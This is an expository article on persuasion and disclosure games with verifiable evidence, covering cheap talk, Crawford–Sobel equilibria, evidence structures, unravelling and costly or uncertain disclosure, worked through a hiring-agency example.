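# Persuasion and delegation with verifiable evidence

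## What words alone can achieve between an informed party and a decision-maker

Persuasion with verifiable evidence is a topic in game theory, the mathematical study of situations in which one party's best choice depends on what another party does. One party, the *sender*, knows a fact that the other, the *receiver*, does not, and the receiver must make a decision that depends on it. The sender wants the same decision whatever the fact is, and he can support his request with proof, such as a diploma or a laboratory report, which he can withhold but not forge. The usual examples are a prosecutor addressing a judge and a job candidate addressing an employer. *Algorithmic Persuasion with Evidence* (Hoefer, Manurangsi and Psomas, 2024) covers both in one small model.

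In that model the unknown fact is the *state*. Chance picks the state from a list, with probabilities that both parties know (the *prior*), and only the sender sees which one was picked. The receiver then accepts or rejects. A state is *acceptable* if a receiver who knew it would accept, and *rejectable* otherwise. The receiver earns 1 for a right decision and 0 for a wrong one. The sender earns 1 if the receiver accepts and 0 if the receiver rejects, in every state. Since both kinds of mistake are equally bad for the receiver, she accepts when she thinks the state is more likely to be acceptable than rejectable.

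Proof is worth whatever it adds to plain talk, so the natural starting point is a sender who can only talk.

### An agency, a firm and 100 applicants

An employment agency puts applicants forward to a firm. The agency knows each of them well and wants the firm to hire them all. The firm wants only those who are good at the job. Of every 100 applicants, 35 are good and 65 are bad, and some of them hold papers:

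| What the applicant holds | Good | Bad | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A certificate | 25 | 5 | 30 |
| A reference letter only | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Nothing | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| All applicants | 35 | 65 | 100 |

The certificates are genuine, but five of the thirty holders are bad at the job. The states are the five kinds of applicant that occur in the table, and dividing each count by 100 gives the prior. For example, a random applicant is good and holds a certificate with probability 0.25, and is bad and holds one with probability 0.05. The agency can also stay silent about anyone. The firm decides on each application separately and cannot hold the agency to a quota of 35 recommendations. The number 100 only turns probabilities into head counts.

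In the first benchmark, the firm can see who is good. It hires those 35 applicants and rejects the other 65, so the agency gets 35 and the firm makes 100 right decisions. In the second, the firm knows only the prior. It rejects everyone because each applicant is more likely to be bad than good, so the agency gets 0 and the firm makes 65 right decisions.

### Why the firm cannot believe the agency

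Suppose the agency shows no papers and can only talk. It can say anything about anyone, and nobody can check. Game theorists call this *cheap talk*, which Sobel (2007), in *Signaling Games*, defines as a game in which neither party's payoff depends directly on the message. This excludes signals such as years of study, which work because they take effort, and take less of it for an able worker than for a weak one. Talk can still matter because, as Farrell and Rabin (1996) point out in *Cheap Talk*, people respond to it and their responses affect payoffs.

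The firm can use *Bayes' rule* to interpret a recommendation once it has a view of how the agency uses its words. The probability of a state after a message equals the prior probability of the state, times the probability that the sender uses that message in that state, divided by the overall probability of the message. Suppose the firm believes that, out of 100 applicants, the agency calls all 35 good ones "strong" but also 13 bad ones. Then 48 applicants carry the label, and a "strong" applicant is good with probability 35/48, or about 73%, so the firm is better off hiring.

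But the agency then does well to call the other 52 bad applicants "strong" too, and the firm's belief turns out to be wrong. What the theory looks for is an *equilibrium*: strategies from which neither side gains by departing, with beliefs that fit them. In his lecture notes on cheap talk, Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4*, splits this into three conditions. Each message the sender uses must be one of his best, given how the receiver responds. Each response must be the receiver's best, given what she believes. And her beliefs must follow from Bayes' rule after every message that the sender does in fact use. (After a message that he never uses, the rule would divide by zero, and she may believe a wider range of things.)

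In the agency's case, the firm rejects everyone in every equilibrium. If the firm accepted some message at least some of the time, the agency would send only the messages with the highest chance of acceptance, for good and bad applicants alike. Those messages would together cover all 35 good applicants and all 65 bad ones, so at least one would cover more bad applicants than good. The firm's best response to that message is to always reject, so that message could not have had a chance of acceptance above zero. Therefore no message is ever accepted, the agency gets 0, and the firm is right on 65 applicants.

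The result does not depend on how many messages the agency can send. Hoefer and colleagues make essentially the same argument for a smaller case, with one acceptable state of probability 0.25, one rejectable state of probability 0.75, and two messages that the sender can use in either state. There too, the receiver always rejects. If the firm instead faced 65 good applicants and 35 bad ones, the same reasoning would have it hire everybody. In both cases the firm acts only on its prior.

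Both sides do worse than under full information, because the firm turns away 35 good applicants it would otherwise hire. The agency would like the firm to know who those 35 are, even if that exposed the rest as bad. But it cannot convey this in words, because any statement that got a good applicant hired would get a bad one hired too. Sobel states the general principle that if every type of sender ranks the receiver's actions in the same order, with no ties, the receiver takes only one action in equilibrium.

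The result assumes that the agency lies whenever it benefits from lying. Farrell and Rabin remark that real people seem to lie less than this, and to doubt each other less. A firm dealing with a partly honest agency might learn something from it, but it would be relying on the agency's scruples, which the payoffs do not include.

### When interests partly agree

The agency fails because what it wants does not depend on the truth. Farrell and Rabin show how much changes when it does, using the example of an applicant, Sally, and an employer, Rayco, that has two jobs to fill. One job needs high ability. The other suits someone of low ability, and an able person would do it badly. Rayco thinks Sally is equally likely to have high or low ability. If Sally would be bored in the easy job when able and overwhelmed in the demanding one when not, she can tell Rayco her ability. Rayco can believe her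 because a lie would put her in the wrong job.

If the demanding job pays more, Sally wants it whether or not she is able, so Rayco learns nothing from her claims about her ability. Farrell and Rabin give Rayco a payoff of 1 for an able Sally in the demanding job, 3 for a less able Sally in the easy one, and 0 for either mismatch. If she is equally likely to be able or less able, Rayco expects 0.5 from the demanding job and 1.5 from the easy one, so it gives her the easy one even if she is able and says so.

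Most advice falls between these cases, and *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) is the classic treatment of it. In its model, the receiver chooses from a range of actions instead of accepting or rejecting, and the sender wants a slightly higher action than the receiver does. In the hiring example, let the state be an applicant's ability, equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1, and let the firm choose the grade of the post. The firm wants the grade to equal the ability, and the agency wants it higher by a fixed amount, the *bias*, here 0.1. Each side loses the square of the distance between the actual grade and the one it wants.

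Exact reports cannot work because the agency wants each grade to be 0.1 above the applicant's ability. If the firm took reported numbers at face value, the agency would report 0.4 for an applicant of ability 0.3. The firm would learn to subtract 0.1, the agency would add another 0.1, and so on. Vague reports avoid this problem. Suppose the agency says only "low" or "high", where "low" means an ability below some cutoff. The firm's best guess is the middle of the range that the word covers, so it gives that grade. For an applicant at the cutoff, the agency must find the two grades equally attractive, or it would shift the boundary. The cutoff is therefore 0.3, because the grades are then 0.15 and 0.65, and the agency's preferred grade of 0.4 is 0.25 from each.

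The agency then tells the truth about the other applicants. For an applicant with ability 0.2, it wants a grade of 0.3. Saying "low" produces a grade 0.15 away from that and saying "high" produces one 0.35 away, so the agency says "low" even though it would like the firm to think a little better of the applicant. Farrell and Rabin explain that the only exaggerations available are too large to be tempting.

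The same indifference condition limits how precise the agency's messages can be. For a uniform state, Wolitzky derives from it that each interval is longer than the one below it by four times the bias. Here that means lengths of 0.3 and 0.7. Three intervals would need lengths of x, x + 0.4 and x + 0.8, which add up to more than 1.2 when the whole range has length 1, so two is the limit. *Linguistic Indirectness in Public Cheap-Talk Games* (2025) restates the general thresholds: at most two intervals are possible when the bias is at least 1/12 but below 1/4, and the agency can convey nothing when it is 1/4 or more. As the bias shrinks towards zero, the number of possible intervals grows without limit.

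Crawford and Sobel proved that every equilibrium has this form for a much wider class of preferences. The sender in effect reports only which interval the state lies in, and there is a largest possible number of intervals, with an equilibrium for each smaller number as well. The number is finite because the sender's and the receiver's favourite actions always differ by some minimum amount. Any two actions that the sender can bring about must then lie at least that far apart, and only so many fit between 0 and 1. (Wolitzky notes that the original argument for the smaller numbers contained an error, which Kandori and Kono corrected in 2019.)

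Without any information, the firm would set every grade at 0.5 and lose 1/12, or about 0.083, on average. Even this crude code of "low" and "high" reduces that loss to about 0.031. The agency's average loss is always the firm's plus the square of the bias, 0.01, so it falls from about 0.093 to 0.041. Before seeing the applicant, the agency therefore also prefers more informative messages. It would most like to be an agency that always told the exact truth, although once it has seen the applicant it would rather exaggerate.

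This model, like every other cheap-talk game, also has an equilibrium in which the firm ignores everything the agency says. If the firm pays no attention, the agency may as well talk at random, and if the agency talks at random, the firm is right to pay no attention. Game theorists call this *babbling*. Farrell and Rabin think it is an absurd prediction for a Sally who has no reason to lie, since people who share a language start from the usual meaning of words and then ask why the speaker would want them believed. Sobel describes a more formal test, introduced by Kartik, which an equilibrium fails if a sender in the lowest state would rather have the receiver know it. With a bias of 0.1, the agency wants a grade of 0.1 for an applicant of ability 0. Babbling yields 0.5, while revealing the applicant's ability would yield 0, which is closer to 0.1, so babbling fails. The two-interval equilibrium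 yields 0.15, which is closer still, so it passes.

A sender and a decision-maker can also have partly aligned interests when they seem to have none. Wolitzky gives an example from Chakraborty and Harbaugh in which a seller has two goods and a buyer will take at most one. The seller cares only about making a sale. Each good's value to the buyer is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1, and so is the value to her of keeping her money. If the seller says nothing, she buys with probability 1/2. If he says which good is better, she buys with probability 2/3, and she can believe him because he does not mind which one she takes. This does not help the employment agency, because its firm only decides whether to hire a single applicant, and the agency is not indifferent between those two choices. Wolitzky also doubts that the seller would stay honest if he had a slight private preference for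 one of the goods, since that preference would then decide which good he said was better.

### What could change the result

Wolitzky distinguishes cheap talk from related games by three conditions, which hold in all of these cheap-talk games. The sender can use any message in any state, the receiver cannot *commit* to a strategy, and the sender cannot commit either. To commit is to announce a strategy in advance and be bound by it.

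Lifting the second condition alone would not help the firm. Whatever hiring rule the firm committed to, the agency would send the message that gave each applicant the best chance. All applicants would therefore have the same chance of being hired, and the firm would do best to set that chance at zero. A sender who could commit to a rule for choosing messages would gain even from words alone. In the small example of Hoefer and colleagues, the sender's chance of acceptance would rise from 0 to one half. Economists call this *Bayesian persuasion*.

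Once the agency can show papers again, these conditions lead to three questions. What changes when a message can prove something, because the agency can show a certificate only for an applicant who has one? What changes when the firm first commits to which papers it will accept, and the agency then chooses what to show? And what changes when the agency first commits to which papers it will show for which applicants, and the firm then draws its own conclusions?

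## What a piece of evidence proves

What a piece of evidence proves depends on who else could have shown it. A certificate proves to a firm that an applicant is good if only good applicants hold it, and proves nothing if every applicant does. *A study in the pragmatics of persuasion* (Glazer and Rubinstein, 2006) turns this idea into a definition that Hoefer and colleagues also use. Each state has a list of messages, and the sender picks one from the true state's list. Sending that message proves that the true state is one of those whose lists include it. If the sender can show two documents together, the pair counts as another message on the list.

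In the hiring example, every applicant with a certificate also holds a reference letter (hence the word "only" in the table of applicants), and the agency can stay silent about anyone. That gives these lists:

| State | Out of 100 | Certificate | Letter | Silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good, certificate and letter | 25 | yes | yes | yes |
| Bad, certificate and letter | 5 | yes | yes | yes |
| Good, letter only | 10 | no | yes | yes |
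| Bad, letter only | 20 | no | yes | yes |
| Bad, no papers | 40 | no | no | yes |

This is the example's *evidence structure*. As a graph, it has the five states in one column, the three messages in another, and a line joining a state to a message wherever the table has a "yes". The certificate has two lines, the letter has four, and silence has five. Cheap talk is the graph with all 15 possible lines, where every message is joined to all five states and so rules out none.

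The lines determine what a message proves, but the firm's estimate also depends on how the agency chooses its messages. A letter always rules out the 40 applicants with no papers. If the agency showed only the letter for everyone who had one, 35 of those 60 applicants would be good, and the firm should hire them. If it instead showed a certificate for everyone who had one, 10 good and 20 bad applicants would be shown with only a letter, and the firm should reject them.

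Glazer and Rubinstein make the same point with an election that has ten voters. Someone who knows all ten opinions mentions three voters who support candidate A. In a friendly conversation, you would take the three as typical and expect A to win. If the speaker is trying to persuade you that A will win, you suspect that he picked them because they support A. Either way, he has proved only that A has at least three votes.

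### Having a paper and lacking one

The agency can prove that an applicant has a letter, but it cannot prove that an applicant has none. Staying silent doesn't prove it, because the agency can stay silent about any applicant. Glazer and Rubinstein stress this because their model looks equivalent to one that describes each state as a row of yes-or-no answers, one for each message, and lets the sender reveal any of them. In that model, the agency could prove that an applicant has no letter by revealing the "no", which their definition does not allow.

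*Hard Evidence and Mechanism Design* (Bull and Watson, 2002) gives the example of an archaeologist who may have found a rare coin. He can prove that he has the coin by producing it, but he cannot prove that he doesn't have it, because nobody can search every place where he might have hidden it.

Proving a negative requires a separate document that exists only when the negative is true. In *Evidence Disclosure and Verifiability* (Bull and Watson, 2004), a debtor who has paid can show a receipt or a cancelled cheque. If he has not paid, the creditor can show the bank's notice that the cheque bounced. Each side can also bring a friend or colleague to testify in its favour. Bull and Watson call such testimony *cheap* because it is available whether or not the debtor paid. The receipt is *positive evidence* of payment, and the failure to show one is *negative evidence* of non-payment.

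Negative evidence is weaker because it depends on what the holder of the document wants. Suppose one party to a contract has a document in state A and nobody has a document in state B. The contract can pay him more in A than in B, because he will then want to show the document. It cannot charge him more in A, because he would then hide it.

The party that holds the evidence may therefore have no use for it. In an example from *Direct Implementation with Evidence* (Banerjee, Chen and Sun, 2023), a government must decide on a building project whose threat to the environment is low, medium or high. The building firm and an environmental organisation both know that the threat is medium. The firm wants to build, but it can prove only that the threat is not low, and cannot prove that it is not high. The organisation can prove nothing.

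### Fullest reports and reports that are hard to copy

At the opposite extreme from cheap talk, the sender can prove any true statement. Hoefer and colleagues call this *proof of membership*. Each message is a set of states, and the sender can send any set that contains the true state. With five states there are 31 such sets, and each state belongs to 16 of them. The agency could then prove that each of the 35 good applicants is good, without revealing anything more, and the firm could hire only them.

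The set of all five states is also a message, and it proves nothing. A message that is available in every state is a *global signal*. Silence is usually a global signal, but some procedures don't allow it. Suppose a firm's application form requires exactly one diploma, and applicants have an accounting diploma, a law diploma, or both. Those with one must attach it, and those with both must choose which to attach. This structure, which Bull and Watson use with abstract labels, has no global signal. Applicants with both diplomas also can't prove that they have both, because someone with only one of them could attach the same diploma.

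Bull and Watson call an evidence structure *normal* if every state has a fullest report, meaning a message on that state's list such that anyone who can copy it can also copy the rest of the list. The agency's structure is normal. The fullest report is the certificate for those who have one, the letter for those with only a letter, and silence for the rest. The diploma form is not normal, because someone with only an accounting diploma can copy one of the two messages of an applicant who has both, but not the other. The firm could make it normal by letting applicants attach both. A structure is normal whenever the sender can show any combination of the papers he has.

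*Persuasion and dynamic communication* (Sher, 2014) introduced a weaker condition, *foresight*, which takes account of what the receiver wants. Each acceptable state must have a message that is hardest for senders in rejectable states to copy, meaning that any rejectable state with this message also has all the acceptable state's other messages. If the firm wants only people with both diplomas, the form fails this test too, because some rejectable applicants have only the accounting diploma and others have only the law diploma. If the firm wants anyone with an accounting diploma, foresight holds. An applicant with both should attach that one, since no rejectable applicant has it. Sher chose the name because the sender can foresee which proof the receiver would ask for.

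Foresight can hold for simple reasons. In Sher's example, a receiver wants to accept only honest speakers. Each honest speaker has a single message, while the others choose among several. An honest speaker's only message is therefore his hardest to copy. Foresight also holds whenever there is only one rejectable state. If the sender has a message that is unavailable in that state, he can use it. Otherwise, all his messages are equally easy to copy.

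Normality often fails because time is short. In an example by Glazer and Rubinstein, each of five facts is equally likely to support the speaker or not. The listener wants to accept if at least three do, and the speaker can show only a limited number of supporting facts. The limit decides which conditions hold:

| Most facts the speaker may show | Normality | Foresight |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | holds | holds |
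| 3 or 4 | fails | holds |
| 1 or 2 | fails | fails |

If speakers can show at most three facts, a speaker with four supporting facts has no single report that proves everything he could prove. But any three are enough to distinguish him from speakers in rejectable states, none of whom has three. If the limit is two, a speaker with facts 1, 2 and 3 can show any two of them, but someone with only those two facts can show the same pair. No pair is harder to copy than another.

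Sets are nested, or *laminar*, when any two that overlap lie one inside the other. Hoefer and colleagues study *laminar states*, where the sets of states that the messages prove are nested, and *laminar signals*, where the lists of messages are nested. Either property can make the best rules easier to compute.

The agency's example has both laminar signals and laminar states, because the certificate covers 30 applicants, who are among the 60 with letters, who are among all 100. The diploma form has laminar signals, because the list with both diplomas contains the other two lists, which do not overlap. But it does not have laminar states, because the two diplomas cover overlapping groups. The diploma form also shows that nesting does not guarantee foresight, since it lacks foresight if the firm wants people with both diplomas.

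*Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (Jiang, 2019) gives an example with laminar states. A hedge fund manager has traded for some time before opening the fund to outside investors, who do not know when the trading began. The manager can leave out the earliest weeks but cannot cut weeks from the middle. Each disclosed stretch proves that the full record ends with that stretch. If one record ends with two different stretches, the shorter must be the tail of the longer, so the sets of records they leave possible are nested. The structure is also normal, since the complete record is the fullest report. But investors can never be sure they have seen the complete record, because any record could be the end of a longer one.

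Jiang describes all this by listing whom each sender can pass for, without mentioning papers. Every sender can pass for himself. If a first sender can pass for a second, and the second for a third, the first can pass for the third. A standard method in economics fails without this last property.

### When lies are only partly possible

Economists who look for the receiver's best rule usually rely on the *revelation principle*. Whatever a rule can achieve with any set of messages, another rule can achieve by asking the sender for the state and making a truthful answer his best choice. The new rule treats the answer "state 2" as the message that a sender in state 2 would have sent under the old rule. Lying then gets him only what a different message would have got him under the old rule, and he had already chosen not to send that message.

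*Partially Verifiable Information and Mechanism Design* (Green and Laffont, 1986) studies senders who can tell some lies but not others. Its counterexample has three states and two outcomes, and the sender prefers the same outcome in every state. *Mechanism Design with Partially Verifiable Information* (Strausz, 2017) restates this example. In hiring terms, suppose applicants have skill level 1, 2 or 3 and can present as their own level or one level higher. The firm wants to hire levels 2 and 3.

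The firm can do this perfectly by hiring only applicants who present as level 3. Level 3 applicants do so honestly, level 2 applicants do so by bluffing, and level 1 applicants cannot. If the firm wants level 2 applicants to tell the truth, it must also hire those who present as level 2, and then level 1 applicants get hired by bluffing. The usual argument fails because the new rule treats a claim of "2" like a claim of "3", which gives level 1 applicants the benefit of a claim they could not have made themselves.

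Green and Laffont's *nested range condition* excludes such cases by requiring that a sender who can claim to be in another state can also make every claim available in that state. The example violates the condition because a sender at level 1 can claim level 2 and a sender at level 2 can claim level 3, but a sender at level 1 cannot claim level 3. Truthful reports suffice for every goal the receiver might have exactly when the condition holds.

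One way to restore the condition in the example is to stop level 1 applicants from presenting as level 2. The firm could then hire everyone who presented as level 2 or 3, and nobody would need to lie. Two other changes would also restore the condition, but they would make the firm's goal impossible to achieve. If level 1 applicants could also present as level 3, no rule could separate them from level 3 applicants. If level 2 applicants could not present as level 3, they would have to present as level 2, and level 1 applicants could do the same. In either case, the firm would do as well by asking for the truth as it would under any other rule.

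Strausz's remedy is to separate what the sender claims from what he must show. An applicant first states his level without proof, and the rule then specifies the evidence he must present. Anyone who claims level 2 or 3 must present as level 3. Level 2 applicants can then state their level truthfully and still pass the test, while level 1 applicants gain nothing by claiming to be level 2. A receiver can enforce such a rule if some outcome is bad for the sender in every state. In persuasion, rejection is always bad for the sender, so the firm can reject anyone who presents the wrong evidence.

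### When a full report is enough

Bull and Watson treat claims and evidence as separate, because only the holder of a document can decide to produce it. They find that the receiver can always ask the sender to state the truth and show some suitable evidence with it. But which evidence is suitable may depend on the receiver's goal. On the diploma form, an applicant with both diplomas must attach the accounting one if the firm wants everyone who has studied accounting, and the law one if it wants everyone who has studied law. So neither diploma is always the right one to attach to the claim "I have both".

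This problem goes away under normality. Whatever the receiver's goal, she can ask for the truth and the fullest report. Anyone who can copy that report can also copy everything else its true sender could have shown, so asking for it creates no new ways to lie. The bluffing example is not normal, since a level 2 applicant can present as 2 or 3, but a level 1 applicant can copy only one of these.

Bull and Watson prove a stronger result for contracts between two parties who both know the state, when a court can only order one to pay the other. If the court can enforce a set of payments at all, it can do so with both parties showing every document they have. They can leave out duplicates and testimony that could be given in any state, because neither helps to tell states apart. A reply, *Cheap messages in court*, shows that such testimony does help if the court can also impose outcomes that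 leave both parties worse off than they need be.

Without normality, the order in which people speak can matter. An example adapted from Bull and Watson involves a supplier and a customer who owes money unless he has paid two instalments. The customer has the first receipt, the second, or both, and must show the court exactly one. The supplier knows which receipts he has. If both sides make their submissions at the same time, a customer with both receipts might show the first while the supplier claims that the second instalment is missing. The court cannot tell this case from one where the second instalment really is missing.

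The court can solve the problem by making the supplier speak first and name the missing instalment. A customer who has paid both then shows the receipt for that instalment, so the supplier has no reason to lie. If the customer could show both receipts together, the structure would be normal and the order would not matter. Bull and Watson prove more generally that, under normality, a single round with truthful claims and full reports can achieve any result that taking turns can.

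## Why withheld evidence is often inferred, and when it is not

A receiver who sets rules in advance can demand the fullest report and reject anyone who shows less. Most buyers, employers and investors set no such rules. They see what the other side chooses to show and then do what seems best. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, and Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, both explain why they may still learn everything.

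### How silence unravels

Suppose a seller has one item whose quality is 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5, with equal probability. The buyer cannot see the quality and pays whatever she expects it to be. The seller can prove the true quality for free or say nothing. If sellers of every quality said nothing, the buyer would pay 3. A seller with quality 5 would then do better to prove it and get 5, and one with quality 4 would do better to prove it and get 4. That leaves qualities 1 to 3 silent, and the buyer's price for a silent seller falls to 2. The process continues:

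| Silent qualities | Price after silence | Qualities that gain by disclosing |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 3 | 4 and 5 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 1, 2 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | none |

Economists call this *unravelling*. The rounds don't have to take place, because the buyer can work them out in her head and offer 1 to any silent seller from the start.

Grossman also lets the seller make vague statements, as long as they are true. His example is a box that holds up to 100 apples. If the seller says it contains at least six, the buyer should conclude it contains exactly six, since a seller with seven would have said "at least seven" and got a better price. The buyer thus reads every statement as the worst thing it could mean, an attitude Milgrom calls "extreme skepticism". The seller can then do no better than tell her everything.

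A seller of quality *q* can always prove it and get *q*, so in equilibrium he never gets less than *q*. The buyer's expectations follow Bayes' rule, so the average price she pays equals the average quality. If some sellers got more than their quality, others would have to get less, and none do. So every seller gets what his item is worth, however many qualities there are and however likely each one is. In Milgrom's version the buyer chooses how much to buy at a given price, and the same reasoning applies to her estimate of the quality.

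Milgrom rules out an outcome like babbling, in which the buyer ignores all proof and the seller therefore has no reason to show any. A buyer who has seen proof of quality 5 would be acting against her own interest if she ignored it.

Unravelling leads to disclosure of the evidence, which may not establish the whole truth. Suppose the firm in the hiring example paid each applicant a wage equal to the probability that he or she is good, and the agency wanted wages to be high. The agency would show all 30 certificates, and their holders would earn 25/30. It would also show a letter for each of the 30 applicants who have only a letter, and they would earn 10/30. The 40 applicants without documents would earn nothing. The five bad applicants with certificates would still earn as much as the good ones with certificates, because no document distinguishes them.

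The argument has five premises. The buyer knows that the seller has proof of quality, and the seller can show it for free. The price the buyer will pay rises with every small improvement in her estimate of the quality. She is sceptical enough to infer the lowest quality from silence. The seller wants a higher price whatever the quality is.

### Evidence that may not exist

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information such as earnings forecasts, whose release would move the share price without affecting future earnings. One answer is that a manager may have no forecast and cannot prove that he has none. Investors then can't tell whether a silent manager has no forecast or is withholding a bad one.

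Smith, in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, gives the equation for this case. Let quality be any number from 0 to 1, all equally likely, and let the seller have proof with probability one half, whatever the quality. A seller with proof shows it if his quality is above the price after silence, so that price is also the threshold for disclosure, *t*. Two groups stay silent:

- sellers without proof, who make up 1/2 of all sellers and have an average quality of 1/2;
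- sellers with proof of a quality below *t*, who make up *t*/2 of all sellers and have an average quality of *t*/2.

The buyer pays the average quality of the two groups together:

(1/2 × 1/2 + *t*/2 × *t*/2) / (1/2 + *t*/2) = (1 + *t*²) / (2 + 2*t*)

Setting this equal to *t* gives *t*² + 2*t* − 1 = 0, so *t* is √2 − 1, or about 0.414.

Out of 100 sellers, about 29 prove their quality, 21 hide their proof and 50 have no proof. The buyer pays each of the 71 silent sellers 0.414, which is the average value of their items, so she loses nothing on average. The 21 who hide their proof gain at the expense of the 50 who have none, because their items are worth about 0.207 on average, compared with 0.5 for the other group.

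Some sellers withhold proof even when very few others lack it. If a share *p* of sellers has no proof, the same steps give a threshold of √*p* / (1 + √*p*). When only one seller in 100 lacks proof, the threshold is 0.091, so about 9% of the sellers who have proof still withhold it. Smith cites a result by Acharya, DeMarzo and Kremer that the price after silence is lower in equilibrium than under any other pattern of disclosure, so the buyer is still as pessimistic about silence as any pattern of disclosure could justify.

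Jung and Kwon (1988), in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*, point out that a manager can later reveal that he was withholding evidence. Suppose a seller has proof that his quality is 0.3 but has stayed silent to get 0.414. The buyer then learns from someone else that the quality is at most 0.5, which halves the value of silence to 0.207. The seller now does better by showing his proof, but doing so reveals that he probably had it all along.

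Receivers can also be unsure how much evidence exists. In Jiang's hedge fund example, investors judge a fund by how many more good weeks than bad ones it has had, and the manager can omit only the earliest weeks. The manager always shows at least the stretch with the largest surplus of good weeks. If two stretches tie, the manager shows at least the longer one, because some managers with shorter records could not match it. Sometimes the manager also includes a run of poor early weeks that does not improve the surplus.

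Milgrom considers a buyer who knows how many facts the seller has but can take in only some of them. If there are ten test results and she can take in three, the seller shows her the best three. She can then infer only that the other seven are no better than the worst of those three.

### Proof at a price

Jovanovic in 1982 and Verrecchia in 1983 kept the assumption that everyone has proof but made showing it costly. Let quality again be anything from 0 to 1, and suppose disclosure costs the seller 0.1. A seller at the threshold *t* gets *t* − 0.1 by disclosing and *t*/2, the average quality of the silent sellers, by staying silent. These are equal when *t* = 0.2, so the lowest fifth of sellers stay silent and the buyer pays each of them 0.1. A seller with quality 0.15 stays silent because proving his quality would leave him with 0.05.

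Unravelling stops here because even the best of the silent sellers would gain no more from disclosing than it costs. In general, the threshold is twice the cost, and nobody discloses if the cost is more than 0.5. A cost of 0.01 would keep only 2% of sellers silent, far fewer than would stay silent if there were a 1% chance that a seller had no proof.

Sellers would be better off on average if none of them could disclose. The average price is 0.5 either way, but when disclosure is possible, four fifths of sellers pay 0.1 for proof, an average cost of 0.08 per seller. Smith notes that a firm would therefore like to commit never to disclose. But it would want to break that commitment once it had good news.

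The cost of disclosure can also be profit lost to a competitor. In his survey *Essays on Disclosure*, Verrecchia (2001) describes a firm that knows demand for its product will be strong. If it tells investors, its competitor also finds out and produces more, so the cost of disclosure grows with the good news. Smith reports that some models of this kind have equilibria in which firms disclose only middling news. Smith also gives a case where cost is a more likely explanation for silence than missing evidence. Companies often black out parts of the contracts they must file with the American securities regulator, even though they know what those contracts contain.

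Grossman argues that a warranty can replace proof of quality when proof is too expensive. Suppose a car may break down, and the dealer knows the odds. If the dealer promises to cover the whole loss from a breakdown, a buyer who dislikes risk will pay up to the same fixed price whatever the odds. Any other contract that earned the dealer more would leave the buyer worse off than not buying, so she should be suspicious of a partial warranty. Good and bad dealers therefore offer the same full warranty, and the buyer gets the same deal as if she had known the quality, without learning it. Grossman says he is surprised that warranties are not more common.

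### A buyer who can only say yes or no

In the first example, a seller with quality 5 revealed his quality because he would get a higher price than a seller with quality 4. He has less reason to do so if he only wants to make a sale at a fixed price. *Persuasion with Verifiable Information* (Titova and Zhang, 2025) shows that full disclosure can fail in this case, even when the sender can prove any true statement for free.

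Suppose the price is fixed at 3.50 and the buyer only decides whether to buy. If she knew the quality, she would buy only 4 or 5. But if sellers with quality 3, 4 and 5 all prove only that their quality is at least 3, the average is 4, so she buys from all three. Sellers with quality 4 and 5 make a sale either way, so they have no reason to prove more, and the seller with quality 3 makes a sale he would have lost under full disclosure. The buyer therefore can't infer from "at least 3" that the quality is exactly 3, unlike in the apple example with a flexible price, where "at least six" meant exactly six.

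Titova and Zhang give two conditions that every equilibrium of this game must satisfy. In each state, the sender must do at least as well as he would if the receiver knew the state, since he could always prove it. The receiver's action must be her best one on average over the states in which she takes it. Full disclosure meets both conditions, and so does the outcome with three sales.

The hiring agency faces the same kind of decision when the firm hires or rejects applicants instead of setting a wage. It can get all 60 letter holders hired by showing only their letters. A good applicant with a certificate gains nothing from showing it, and withholding it helps the 25 bad applicants get hired.

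### Buyers who take silence at face value

Scepticism takes some thought, and buyers may not bother. Suppose everyone has free proof of a quality between 0 and 1, but half of the buyers treat silence as no news and pay 0.5. The other half are sceptical and pay the true average quality of silent sellers, *t*/2. A seller who doesn't know which kind he faces expects 1/4 + *t*/4 from silence. This equals *t* at one third, so a third of sellers stay silent. The naive buyers pay them 0.5 for items worth one sixth on average. (Experimenters have since tested how sceptical people really are.)

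Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, examined the common belief that competition between interested parties brings out all the relevant facts. They found that a single party may be enough, as in the unravelling argument, if the decision-maker is sophisticated and knows both which facts matter and what each party wants. If she lacks that sophistication or knowledge, adding a rival who also knows the truth does not generally solve the problem.

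Competition between informed parties helps most when they want opposite things. Suppose a seller wants the buyer's estimate of quality to be as high as possible, a competitor wants it to be as low as possible, and both can prove the true quality. The competitor will correct a naive buyer's estimate if it is too high, and the seller will correct it if it is too low, so she learns the truth without needing to be sceptical. A manufacturer and a shop that both profit from the sale would not help in this way, because neither would correct an estimate that was too high. As Gentzkow and Kamenica summarise it, Milgrom and Roberts's condition is that in every state, at least one party must want the decision-maker to know that state. Where interests are less opposed, Milgrom and Roberts find that she may need both competition and scepticism.

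### Senders who do not always want more

*Strategic information transmission with verifiable messages* (Seidmann and Winter, 1997) extended Milgrom's result to senders whose preferred action depends on the state, such as the agency that wanted each applicant's grade to be 0.1 above the applicant's ability. Without verifiable evidence, the agency could say only "low" or "high", and the firm's average loss was about 0.031.

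Now suppose the agency can prove each applicant's ability. If it uses the same message for applicants of different abilities, the firm gives them all the grade that matches their average. The most able applicant in the group then gets a lower grade than the firm would give if it knew that applicant's ability. The agency wants an even higher grade than that, so it proves the applicant's ability. The same reasoning applies to any such group, so applicants of different abilities can't share a message. The firm learns every ability and has no loss, while the agency's loss falls from about 0.041 to 0.01. The firm learns every ability whatever the size of the bias, even at 0.25 or more, where unproven claims convey nothing in this example.

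Unraveling depends on the agency always wanting to move grades in the same direction. Suppose instead that it wants every applicant to have a grade of 0.5, perhaps to avoid complaints. If it says nothing about anyone, the firm sets every grade at 0.5, which is exactly what the agency wants, so it has no reason to disclose anything. Full disclosure is also an equilibrium if the firm assumes that an applicant has an ability of 0 whenever the agency is silent. Every applicant's actual ability is at least as close to 0.5 as 0 is, so the agency never gains by staying silent.

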